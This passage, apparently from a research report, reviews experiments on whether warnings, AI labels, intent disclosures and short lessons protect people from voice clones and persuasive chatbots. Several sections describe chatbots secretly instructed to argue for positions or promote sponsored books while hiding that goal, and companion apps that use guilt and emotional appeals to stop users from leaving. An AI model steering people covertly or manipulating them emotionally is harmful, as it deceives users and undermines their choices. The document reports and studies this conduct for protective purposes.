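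Gray and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on deepfake videos in which super-recognizers were no more accurate than anyone else, even though their exceptional eye for faces was the skill that helped most with still images.

Cloned voices are also convincing. In Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified an AI-generated voice as AI only about 60% of the time. The 80% figure may matter more for fraud, because a scammer using a cloned voice usually claims to be the real speaker.

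Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, tried to train 30 young Mandarin speakers to tell human speech from AI clones. The participants judged 297 sentences, listened for 12 minutes to recordings labelled "human" or "AI", then judged new sentences. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.27 to 0.34 for the better clones, which the researchers had tuned on a story recording of roughly 90 seconds, and from 0.51 to 0.76 for the cruder ones. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though 30 listeners may be too few to detect a modest benefit.

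Listeners became much more inclined to answer "AI". Two thirds of the recordings were AI-made, and listeners may have worked that out during the training, so this was not necessarily a mistake. In real phone calls, where most callers are human, the same habit would produce many false alarms.

Yang and colleagues are more optimistic than these results suggest. Brain recordings showed different responses to human and AI speech after the training but not before, which the researchers take as a sign that better training could teach people to use differences they already register. That is possible, but developers of speech software are working to remove those differences.

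*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) used unfamiliar speakers in its experiments, and notes that a clone may be less convincing to a partner or close friend of the real person. Familiarity might help against "distress" scams, but the scammer can have the supposed grandson cry, whisper or call on a bad line, so families should not count on being able to spot a fake.

### When is general caution worth its cost?

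More suspicion can still help, even if people's ability to tell fake from real does not change. Whether it does depends on how many more honest messages people distrust for each extra scam they catch, and on how much harm each mistake does. In the imaginary course, people distrusted 147 more honest messages and caught 3 more scams, a ratio of 49 to 1. The added suspicion therefore helps overall only if missing a scam does more than 49 times as much harm as distrusting an honest message.

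Added suspicion is easily worthwhile for large frauds. Suppose that one in a hundred people who believe an investment scam lose $145,000, the average loss in AI-related investment complaints to the FBI. Believing a scam would then cost $1,450 on average, and the added suspicion would be worthwhile if distrusting an honest message cost less than about $30. Most people lose nothing by ignoring unsolicited investment offers, so they can safely reject them all without judging whether each one is genuine.

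For small frauds, the same suspicion does more harm than good. At the average Ugandan loss of $22, and with the same one-in-a-hundred chance, it would be worthwhile only if distrusting an honest message cost less than half a US cent. Many genuine messages are worth far more than that. Kubilay and colleagues note that governments and companies in developing countries use text messages to give farmers market information and patients health advice, often because they have no other way to reach them. They also cite a survey in which 71% of self-employed Kenyans said they limited their use of digital financial services because they worried about fraud, though the survey does not show that education caused the worry.

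Calls from a bank are harder to classify, because ignoring one can lead to a large loss. A customer who has learned to hang up on anyone claiming to be from the fraud department may miss a real warning that someone is emptying their account. A course should therefore teach people to be cautious about paying without making them unwilling to listen.

The case for general suspicion of news is weak. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, people were good at telling true news from false, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. They already err towards doubt, and a campaign that makes them more suspicious would push them further that way. Most people also see far more true news than false, so even a slight rise in suspicion affects many true stories.

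Modirrousta-Galian and Higham add that doubting the truth can be more harmful than believing a falsehood. In their example from the COVID-19 pandemic, a few people who believed that 5G phone masts caused the disease vandalised masts, while people who rejected the evidence that vaccines work put their own lives and other people's at risk. The comparison is a little selective, since false beliefs can also kill, but it is a good reason to measure belief in true news as well as false news. A warning about chatbots could likewise lower trust in their accurate answers.

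### Checking through a second channel

The difficulty described so far comes from asking people to judge a message by how it looks or sounds. The call-back rule avoids this because a bank employee can check whether the bank really called.

Checking also makes mistaken suspicion much less harmful. People who delete every message they flag lose all 343 honest ones in the example above, while people who check spend a few minutes on each and still receive the honest ones. It is then reasonable to be wary of a request even if it is probably genuine.

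Even so, few people would make 358 phone calls for every 1,000 messages. The rule becomes practical if people decide whether to check based on what they are being asked for, not how suspicious the message seems. They would check every request for money, a password or a security code, even one that seems completely genuine, but not a reminder about a dental appointment. They would then not have to judge whether a message is fake, which people did badly in the experiments. Noticing a request for money is much easier than noticing that a voice is synthetic.

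The family safe word works on the same principle. For news, the closest equivalent is lateral reading, which means checking other sources instead of looking for signs of manipulation on the page.

The second channel has to be independent of the person making the request. Calling a number given in the message only leads back to the scammer, and a reply from a friend's email account proves little if a criminal has taken it over. A video call is no longer a safe way to confirm someone's identity, because criminals can now fake those too. In an online romance with a stranger, the victim may have no trusted number to call, but can still check a recommended investment platform with the regulator.

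Banks and public bodies can make checking easier by publishing one phone number, answering it quickly and telling staff never to object when a customer hangs up to call back. They could also stop sending links and urgent demands by text, since these features misled people in Kenya.

The case for checking rests much more on reasoning than on direct evidence. The Ugandan audio game taught people to stop and check, but the trial did not separate the effect of checking from the rest of the package. The tests in this section could not have detected a benefit from checking, because participants had to label each item on the spot and could not call anyone. To measure it, researchers would have to let participants verify a request and record whether they do so without a reminder, especially when the caller says there is no time.

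## Can a warning or a lesson weaken a chatbot's attempt to persuade?

Calling back exposes an impostor, but it doesn't help against a chatbot that argues for a policy or recommends a hotel, and its facts may well be correct. Four experiments, reported in three 2026 papers, tested whether a short warning or lesson makes people harder to persuade. In each experiment, a warning or lesson had this effect, at least for the next few minutes.

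### How recognising persuasion creates resistance

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what the audience knows. People learn what sellers and advertisers want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. Friestad and Wright called this persuasion knowledge. Researchers also use the term for a person's awareness, at a given moment, that someone is trying to persuade them. A shopper who is told that a jacket suits her will take the compliment differently if it comes from a salesperson on commission rather than a friend.

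*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003), a review of experiments on warnings, describes two main ways that awareness of a persuasion attempt can produce resistance. One is counterargument, in which people who expect a challenge to their views think of objections and of reasons to keep those views. They are most likely to do this when the topic has immediate consequences for them. The other is reactance, in which people resent the threat to their freedom of opinion and reject the message without thinking much about its content. People don't weigh the evidence neutrally in either case, since even counterargument starts from the view they already hold.

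Warnings work in the laboratory. Wood and Quinn describe an earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies in which people who received a warning before a message were less persuaded by it than people who did not. The average correlation was 0.18, or about 0.37 SD by the formula given earlier for financial education. But Wood and Quinn also found that when people cared little about a topic, a warning could move them towards the message before they had heard it, presumably because agreeing early feels better than giving in later.

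The two reviewers included only studies in which the message was due within 15 minutes of the warning, so we can learn little from their results about a lesson taken a month earlier. Timing probably matters, because people have to think of a persuader's motives before they can allow for them. According to lecture notes titled *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) concluded that whether people infer such a motive depends on how readily the idea comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare.

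### A general warning before the conversation

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning only a few sentences long. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to "persuade or manipulate", and that they may present only one side of an issue. It contained no technical detail and no advice on what to do.

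In the first study, 1,992 Americans gave their views on building denser housing and chose which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation. Some of them, chosen at random, read the warning. Everyone then talked with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 for at least three exchanges. The researchers had instructed the model to argue against the participant's position, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle of the scale. Participants then answered the same questions again.

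The second study used a newer model, Grok 4.5, and 15 political questions, such as whether the country would have fewer problems with more emphasis on traditional family ties. Each of the 1,216 participants discussed one question. Some read the general warning, some read it with an extra notice stating which side the AI would take, and some read neither.

In the first study, the warning reduced the shift in attitudes by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, a clearly statistically significant effect. In the second, the general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), and the warning that named the AI's side reduced it by 3.5 points (p = 0.046). Naming the side made no detectable difference, but the study was too small to rule out a difference of about 3 points in either direction.

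Orchinik and Rand combined the two studies and estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48%, with a range of 37% to 60%. The percentage is less certain than this range suggests. Unwarned participants moved by 8.4 points on average, so a 48% cut would be about 4 points. But when the researchers pooled the same effects in points, the reduction was 2.1 points, a quarter of 8.4.

The two calculations weight the results differently. Orchinik and Rand calculated the percentage by dividing the warning's effect on each topic by the shift among unwarned people who discussed that topic. In the second study, each of these unwarned groups had only about 27 people. If one group shifted a lot by chance, the warning would seem more effective on that topic, and the estimate would also seem more precise and count for more in the average. This may have inflated the 48%.

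However, the warnings may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the calculation in points implies. The AI usually argued against people's first answers, and extreme answers tend to be less extreme the second time, so some of the 8.4 points was probably not persuasion. No warning would prevent that part of the change. A cut in persuasion of between a quarter and a half is a reasonable summary of the two studies.

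The warning did not significantly reduce participants' trust in generative AI. On a 100-point scale, trust fell 0.8 points more among warned participants than among unwarned ones, and the data are compatible with an effect anywhere from a 2.4-point reduction to a small increase. This is reassuring, given that scam tips often made people more suspicious of everything. However, trust ratings do not measure sensitivity. To measure that, the researchers would have had to pair some participants with a chatbot that gave balanced answers and check whether the warned ones discounted those too.

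### AI labels and Article 50

European law requires less than Orchinik and Rand's warning provides. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) says that the Act's transparency duties will reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation". The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that telling people they are dealing with an AI should help them avoid overreliance and adjust their trust.

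Providers need not tell people they are dealing with an AI when this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, describes this exception as limited in scope. Most chatbots will therefore carry some notice, so it matters whether the notice protects anyone from persuasion.

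Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this on 1,500 British adults in the last week of July. Each participant talked with a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues, chosen because chatbots had been persuasive on them in an earlier experiment. The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, to win support for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. Its behaviour did not depend on which notice a participant had seen, because the server never received that information.

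One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with the Commission's "AI generated" badge and a sentence explaining that the partner was a chatbot, followed by a banner that stayed on screen throughout the chat. The third group got an intent disclosure, in which the card also named the position the operator had instructed the chatbot to argue for, quoted those instructions and stated that the chatbot would not admit to persuading them. The second and third groups had to keep the card open for at least ten seconds.

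Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, by 13.1 points with the AI label and by 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. The label made no detectable difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out anything more than a small effect. The intent disclosure halved the chatbot's influence.

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In the group with no notice, 98% realised this, and 30% remembered a label that was never there. The third group learned something new. They agreed more strongly that the chatbot had been trying to influence them, and reported more counterarguing. In addition, 15.5% of them typed something like "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with about 7% in each of the other groups.

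People who saw the notice did not become angrier, and they stayed in the conversation slightly longer than people who saw no notice. This fits counterarguing better than reactance as an explanation for their resistance. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing only after they had measured attitudes, so they can't show that it caused the resistance.

The comparison across the two papers is easiest in points:

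| Experiment | Notice | Change in the chatbot's effect (points out of 100) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand, housing | General warning | −1.8 | −2.9 to −0.7 |
| Orchinik and Rand, 15 topics | General warning | −3.2 | −6.5 to 0.0 |
| Orchinik and Rand, 15 topics | General warning and the AI's side | −3.5 | −6.9 to −0.1 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI label | +0.1 | −2.4 to 2.5 |
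| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI label and intent disclosure | −6.8 | −9.2 to −4.4 |

The British effect is larger in points partly because the British chatbot was more persuasive to begin with, which left more room for a reduction. The intent disclosure also had the advantage of telling participants that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose, which most honest operators would not say. That sounds sinister, and some participants may have reacted to the concealment more than to the persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the stated goal, the method and the concealment because they tested all three together.

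AI labels could still be useful despite these results. In the romance-baiting experiment described earlier, nearly everyone believed that their AI partner was human, so they would have learned something important from a label. But criminals will not label their chatbots, and even a label might not have made the AI's arguments less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a study in which AI conversations changed people's beliefs about as much whether or not they thought their partner was human.

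One part of the guidelines comes closer to an intent disclosure. The European Commission says AI agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things should disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. A customer who learns that an agent is acting for the hotel can guess its purpose. But the customer still would not know the agent's instructions, and the guidelines are not binding.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from a different European law, the regulation on political advertising. It requires political advertisements to be recognisable as such and to name their sponsor, and anyone who uses personal data to target the advertisements must explain how. The regulation does not currently cover chatbots.

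Knowing a chatbot's motive does not always change a person's decision. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), more than half of the participants chose a product the chatbot was promoting, even though the researchers had told them beforehand that it would promote products.

### Learning how a language model works

A warning leaves out why a language model can be persuasive or biased in the first place. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built a lesson called LLMimic that explains this by putting the user in the model's place. It takes about 15 minutes and follows the three stages of training:

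- **Pretraining:** the user predicts which word comes next in a text, as a model does with enormous amounts of writing.
- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the user answers questions by imitating examples of good answers.
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback:** the user chooses between two acceptable answers and earns points for the one people would prefer.

Right and wrong choices change a score, and each question ends with a short explanation. Some examples are about persuasion. For instance, users write persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details.

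In December 2025, 274 American adults either took this lesson or watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each then talked with one of three chatbots running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money by any means without naming a cause, and the third helped with a hotel booking while promoting certain hotels as "Featured". The donations and payments were imaginary, though the researchers asked people to treat them as real.

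| Share persuaded | History video | LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to the charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Paid the chatbot with no cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Chose a promoted hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

Fan and colleagues report that the lesson reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded, so a 42% drop in the odds is a smaller drop in the share of people persuaded. That share fell by 11 percentage points, or about a fifth.

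The evidence for even this effect is fragile. After adjustment for participants' education and their experience with AI and persuasion, chance would produce a difference this large 4.5% of the time, just under the conventional limit of 5%. Comparing the two percentages without adjustment gives about 6%. None of the three scenarios shows a significant effect on its own, as expected with so few people in each. The researchers also excluded 39 people after random assignment because they failed an attention check or exceeded the message limit, which can make the groups less comparable.

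If the effect is real, it is unclear what caused it. People who took the lesson rated their own AI literacy higher than those who watched the video (55 versus 51 out of 70). But these ratings did not predict whether a chatbot persuaded them, and Fan and colleagues found no sign that higher literacy or lower trust explained the result. The groups also gave almost the same answers to the two most relevant questions, about noticing AI's influence and preventing it. On this evidence, a sponsor could not judge from a literacy questionnaire alone whether LLMimic makes people harder to persuade.

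A simpler explanation is that the lesson also worked as a warning. People learned how models persuade shortly before a model tried to persuade them, while the history video was on a different subject. To find out whether understanding how models are trained adds anything, researchers would have to compare LLMimic with a warning like the one Orchinik and Rand used. If the two worked equally well, the warning would be preferable because it would cost much less.

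The evidence for an even shorter lesson is weaker. In *Think First, Verify Always*, Aydin (2025) gave 76 Americans a three-minute lesson on forming their own view before consulting AI and confirming important information elsewhere. Another 75 people got a three-minute lesson on software updates, backups and passwords. On a quiz right afterwards, the first group scored 65.3% and the second 57.4%.

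This result is evidence about performance in a test, because none of these people faced a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Aydin built both the lesson and the 18 quiz questions around the same five principles, which include ethical responsibility and transparency, so people who had just read the principles had an obvious advantage. On the awareness questions, which covered recognising threats, the difference was only 4 percentage points and could easily be due to chance.

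### Would a course have the same effect?

Public programs can't assume they would get the same results, because every experiment measured its effect within a single session. The warnings came directly before the conversation, and only a questionnaire separated LLMimic from it. That timing makes them more like just-in-time interventions than courses. Someone who hears the same message at a library would have to remember it months later, while asking a chatbot about something else.

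None of the experiments tested whether the effect fades over time. The closest comparison is the investment-fraud lesson from Burke and colleagues, which had a large immediate effect but no detectable effect after six months. The effect of a short warning might fade faster. Repeating the warning could help, but people might stop reading a notice they see every day, a risk that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise about their own disclosure.

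The participants were also easier to reach than the public, because they were paid volunteers from online panels and the researchers removed people who were not paying attention. In the British experiment, the notice stayed in view for the whole chat, but about a fifth of the people who saw the intent disclosure could not correctly recall it at the end. Many employees at UC San Diego Health closed their phishing lessons immediately, and users of a commercial chatbot have no stronger reason to read a warning.

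People encounter less persuasion in everyday chatbot use than in an experiment that guarantees a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one overtly persuasive conversation moved attitudes about ten times as far as eight weeks of hidden steering, mainly because the topic seldom came up in everyday use. A warning that halved the effect of each persuasive conversation would do little for someone who rarely has one.

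Orchinik and Rand's second study is more encouraging for education, because a general warning worked about as well as one that named the AI's side. If that holds up, people need to remember that whoever runs a chatbot can instruct it to persuade, and to ask what that operator might want. They do not need inside information about a particular chatbot, which no course could give them. A teacher can explain this in a minute, and it does not go out of date as a tip about visual flaws does.

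Researchers don't yet know whether people would remember to ask, but they could find out fairly cheaply. They could teach the general warning to one of two groups, wait a month, and then invite both to an apparently unrelated conversation with a persuasive chatbot. Half of each group would see a reminder just before the conversation. If the earlier lesson helped only people who also saw the reminder, a government would do better to spend its money on notices inside chatbots, or at least to combine them with its courses.

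### The cost to honest persuasion

Persuasive chatbots are not always harmful. Orchinik and Rand point to research in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories and made them less sceptical of science. A warning that halves the effect of every persuasive chatbot also halves the effect of chatbots like these, so it is worthwhile only if the persuasion it prevents would have done more harm than good.

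Current evidence suggests that warnings weaken honest arguments. An automated fact-check by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr rated 95.7% of their chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate, so the intent disclosure halved the influence of a chatbot whose claims were mostly true. In the LLMimic experiment, the share of people who gave to the charity fell by 7 percentage points, and the share who paid the chatbot that had no charitable cause fell by 6 points.

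Fan and colleagues see some signs of better judgment after the lesson. Among people who paid anything, those who took the lesson gave more to the charity than those who watched the video ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). Counting people who gave nothing, the charity received an average of about $50 per person after the lesson and $47 after the video, while the chatbot with no cause received $11 and $20. A good lesson should produce this pattern, but the money was imaginary and only 11 people in each group paid the chatbot with no cause.

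Accurate claims can still mislead when a chatbot leaves out all the evidence against its position. A listener who learns that an argument is one-sided should give it less weight, so participants in the British experiment probably benefited from some of the chatbot's loss of influence. It is hard to judge how much, because nobody knows how far their attitudes should have moved. Researchers could find out by giving another group the best arguments from both sides. If the attitudes of people who saw the disclosure ended up closer to that group's than the attitudes of people who saw no notice, the disclosure would have improved their judgment as well as making them harder to persuade.

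Intent disclosure also puts honest organisations at a disadvantage. British participants who saw the disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. A health service that disclosed that its chatbot aimed to encourage vaccination might lose influence and goodwill, while a dishonest operator could avoid both losses by describing its chatbot as a neutral assistant. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. A general warning from a school or library does not depend on the operator's honesty, but users have to work out which chatbots it applies to.

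## Does awareness help when a chatbot hides its influence?

Someone who knows that chatbots can have hidden instructions still has to notice when a chatbot is following such instructions. Most people in a 2026 shopping experiment did not notice, and even a plain warning had little effect on what they chose.

### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books it displayed to be treated as sponsored, so people choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

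One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For one of these groups, the chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For the other three, the researchers told it to promote the sponsored books. One of the three groups wasn't told about the promotion. Another read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label next to each of them. For the last group, the researchers told the chatbot to promote the books subtly enough to avoid suspicion.

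| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1, before → after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33% → 32% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30% → 27% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 38% → 32% |
| Persuasive chatbot, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 39% → 34% |
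| Persuasive chatbot, avoiding suspicion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38% → 33% |

Moving the sponsored books from a search page to a chatbot did not detectably change how often people chose them. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade, the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled, and the effect was similar across all five models. Subtle persuasion reduced the chatbot's influence by about 20 percentage points, but people still chose sponsored books far more often than with the neutral chatbot.

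A user who watches for exaggerated praise would miss much of what the models did. Sponsored books did best in conversations where the model attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. The researchers did not control which tactics a model used, so this is a correlation. But it is a reason to doubt that people can learn to spot hidden promotion by its style, because a dull description of a rival book doesn't look like advertising.

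### How well did people detect the promotion?

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books the assistant had seemed to favour. Their detection score was the share of their picks that were sponsored, and everyone who said no scored zero.

The scores are low mainly because few people reported any bias. Only 14.6% of people who used the subtle chatbot did, which was not significantly more than with the search page or the neutral chatbot. The people who did report bias were usually right about where it was, as 68% of the books they picked out were sponsored.

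However, a low score does not always mean that people were unaware. In the group with the warning and labels, 60% reported no bias, even though the researchers had told all of them about the promotion. Some may have forgotten or never read the warning, but others probably saw the labels and did not consider an openly labelled advertisement "bias". Asking whether the assistant had promoted any books would have distinguished these two groups.

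The researchers also asked participants not to look up the books online, so the experiment measures how well people detect promotion from the conversation alone. It excludes the most obvious protection, reading a few independent reviews before choosing.

### What people did when they learned the truth

Participants chose between keeping their book and taking $1, once before the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and once afterwards. In each of the three persuasion groups, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points. In the group whose persuasive chatbot gave no warning, 26 of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book switched to the dollar, and five switched the other way.

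Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. But more than 60% of participants preferred a dollar to their book from the start, so most had little to regret. People in all five groups were also about equally confident that their book suited them. The steering probably did little harm, because the sponsored books were chosen at random from popular titles that matched each participant's request. A real sponsor might pay to promote something worse or more expensive, which this experiment did not test.

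### Did the warning fail?

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. This does not show that warnings have no effect, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 12.6-point reduction to a 1.1-point increase, and the experiment was designed to detect differences of about 10 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 5.7 points would have required about 1,200 people in each group, three times as many as the experiment had.

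The comparison is also not fully randomized, because the group with the warning took part in a second study about three weeks after the group without it. Both groups were recruited the same way, so large differences between them are unlikely, but small ones could matter when the effect is small.

Persuasion had raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 points over the neutral chatbot, so the warning removed about a sixth of that effect. The political experiments suggested reductions of between a quarter and a half. The results make a reduction of half, or about 17 points, very unlikely, but a quarter, or 8.6 points, is well within the range they allow. The warning's effect may therefore have been only slightly smaller than the lowest estimate from the political experiments.

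If it really did do worse, one plausible reason is that shoppers had no arguments to counter the chatbot with. Someone with an opinion on housing can think of reasons for it when a chatbot disagrees, but a shopper choosing among five unfamiliar books has no such reasons, and the chatbot that praised one book also described the other four.

They may also have had no reason to resist. A reader who sees the label and likes the sound of the book loses nothing by choosing it. Choosing a free novel also has few immediate consequences, which, according to Wood and Quinn, makes people less likely to think of counterarguments.

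Salvi and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that participants noticed the labels but didn't use them to judge the chatbot's arguments. The familiar label "Sponsored" indicates that someone has paid for a product's position, but not that the assistant will talk down the alternatives. In some conversations, the model presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The difference could also come from what the researchers measured. A 100-point attitude scale can show even a small drop in persuasion, whereas a shopper's choice changes only if doubts about the sponsored book are strong enough to make the shopper prefer another one.

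One larger experiment could test all of these explanations by assigning the warning at random under several conditions:

- **Independent information:** if the warning works better when neutral descriptions appear next to the chatbot's, shoppers had lacked material for counterarguments.
- **Higher stakes:** if it works better when the sponsored product is worse or costs people real money, they had seen no reason to resist.
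- **A fuller warning:** if a sentence about how the chatbot treats rival products works better than a label, the label had told people too little.
- **Ratings of every product:** if the warning lowers ratings of sponsored products but rarely changes choices, the measure had hidden part of its effect.

Until someone runs such an experiment, it is too early to conclude that awareness is useless against commercial persuasion. In the LLMimic experiment, fewer people chose a promoted hotel after the lesson, although that result is not convincing by itself.

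### Hidden political persuasion in ordinary use

A shopping assistant can promote something in every conversation because people ask it for recommendations. A general-purpose chatbot with a political goal has far fewer opportunities to promote it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much this difference matters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

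The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was told to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

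Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have changed about 1% of votes, an estimate indistinguishable from zero, and the overt conversation would have changed 21%.

Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject. Basic income is easier to bring up than most political issues because it is relevant to jobs, money and automation. Questions about abortion, by contrast, made up only 0.04% of conversations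 on the platform.

Rarity does not explain the whole gap, though. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert arguments moved the people who received them by 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the overt effect. The covert arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. The comparison also favours the overt conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately and did not check whether it lasted.

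The covert group noticed something. On five-point scales, they rated the chatbot about 0.13 points higher than the control group did for "trying to persuade" them, and were 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it. Both differences are small, and participants had agreed in advance that they might see persuasive information. A company that argued more often or more forcefully would probably persuade more people but would also be easier to catch.

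Noticing persuasion was not enough to stop it. People who had the overt conversation were far more likely than people who had chatted about autumn to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (a difference of 1.55 SD), but their attitudes still moved by 0.36 SD. Their attitudes might have moved further if they had not noticed, but a person can recognise an attempt to persuade and still find the argument good, so a program should not count recognition as protection.

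### When users raise the subject themselves

In an earlier test of covert persuasion on the same platform, the subject did come up, because the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to tell a random half of them that social media is good for mental health and not to volunteer any harms. It gave the other half a balanced account.

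The one-sided chatbot moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, five times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument about basic income. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD. It was 0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions. Most of the effect came from questions about harm. Eight weeks after the first survey, people who had used the one-sided chatbot were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. The researchers had not registered this test in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main experiment.

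For public education, requests for advice therefore seem more important than the risk of gradual indoctrination through everyday use. Someone who asks a chatbot which book to buy or whether an app is good for a child gives it an opening to influence them, which the covert political chatbot rarely got. They can also check another source most easily then, because they know what their question is. A lesson could teach people to do this before any important purchase or decision, whether or not the answer seems biased, but neither experiment tested such a rule.

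The political effect was small, but Velez and colleagues point out that it could matter in a close election, and a company could reach many millions of people. No user could detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations in their own opinions.

### Emotional appeals at goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. Many earn money from subscriptions or advertising, so they profit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye.

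The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies contained an emotional appeal to stay, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some companions implied that the user was abandoning them, and others described physically holding the user back. The most common type was mild, such as "You're leaving already?", which a human friend might also say. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, made no such appeals in 200 goodbyes, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

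In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. After a polite farewell, people sent 0.2 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds on average. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The paper reports up to 14 times more engagement, but that figure fits only the number of messages, as time spent rose about sixfold. The other four replies had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the polite farewell.

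People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The hint of one more message made them curious, and the more forceful appeals provoked angry replies. Three quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite. One participant offered to come back after 8 p.m., even though the companion had just described grabbing them by the arm.

An extra minute with a companion that participants had just met in a paid experiment is a minor harm. The concern is people who have this conversation every night. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, warns that companions that seem needy can make users feel obliged to look after them. It cites a survey of 123 users of the companion app Replika in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence. Such surveys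 cannot show whether the app caused the dependence or attracted people who were already vulnerable to it.

In a separate experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people to imagine using a companion app and showed them a short written exchange with it. People rated all five appeals as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. But the hint of one more message, which had kept people longest, did not make them more likely to say that they would stop using the app. This suggests that people readily tolerate the most effective tactic, but the participants had not talked to the companion themselves, so the result does not show how they would react to one they used regularly.

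### Reminders that a companion is an AI

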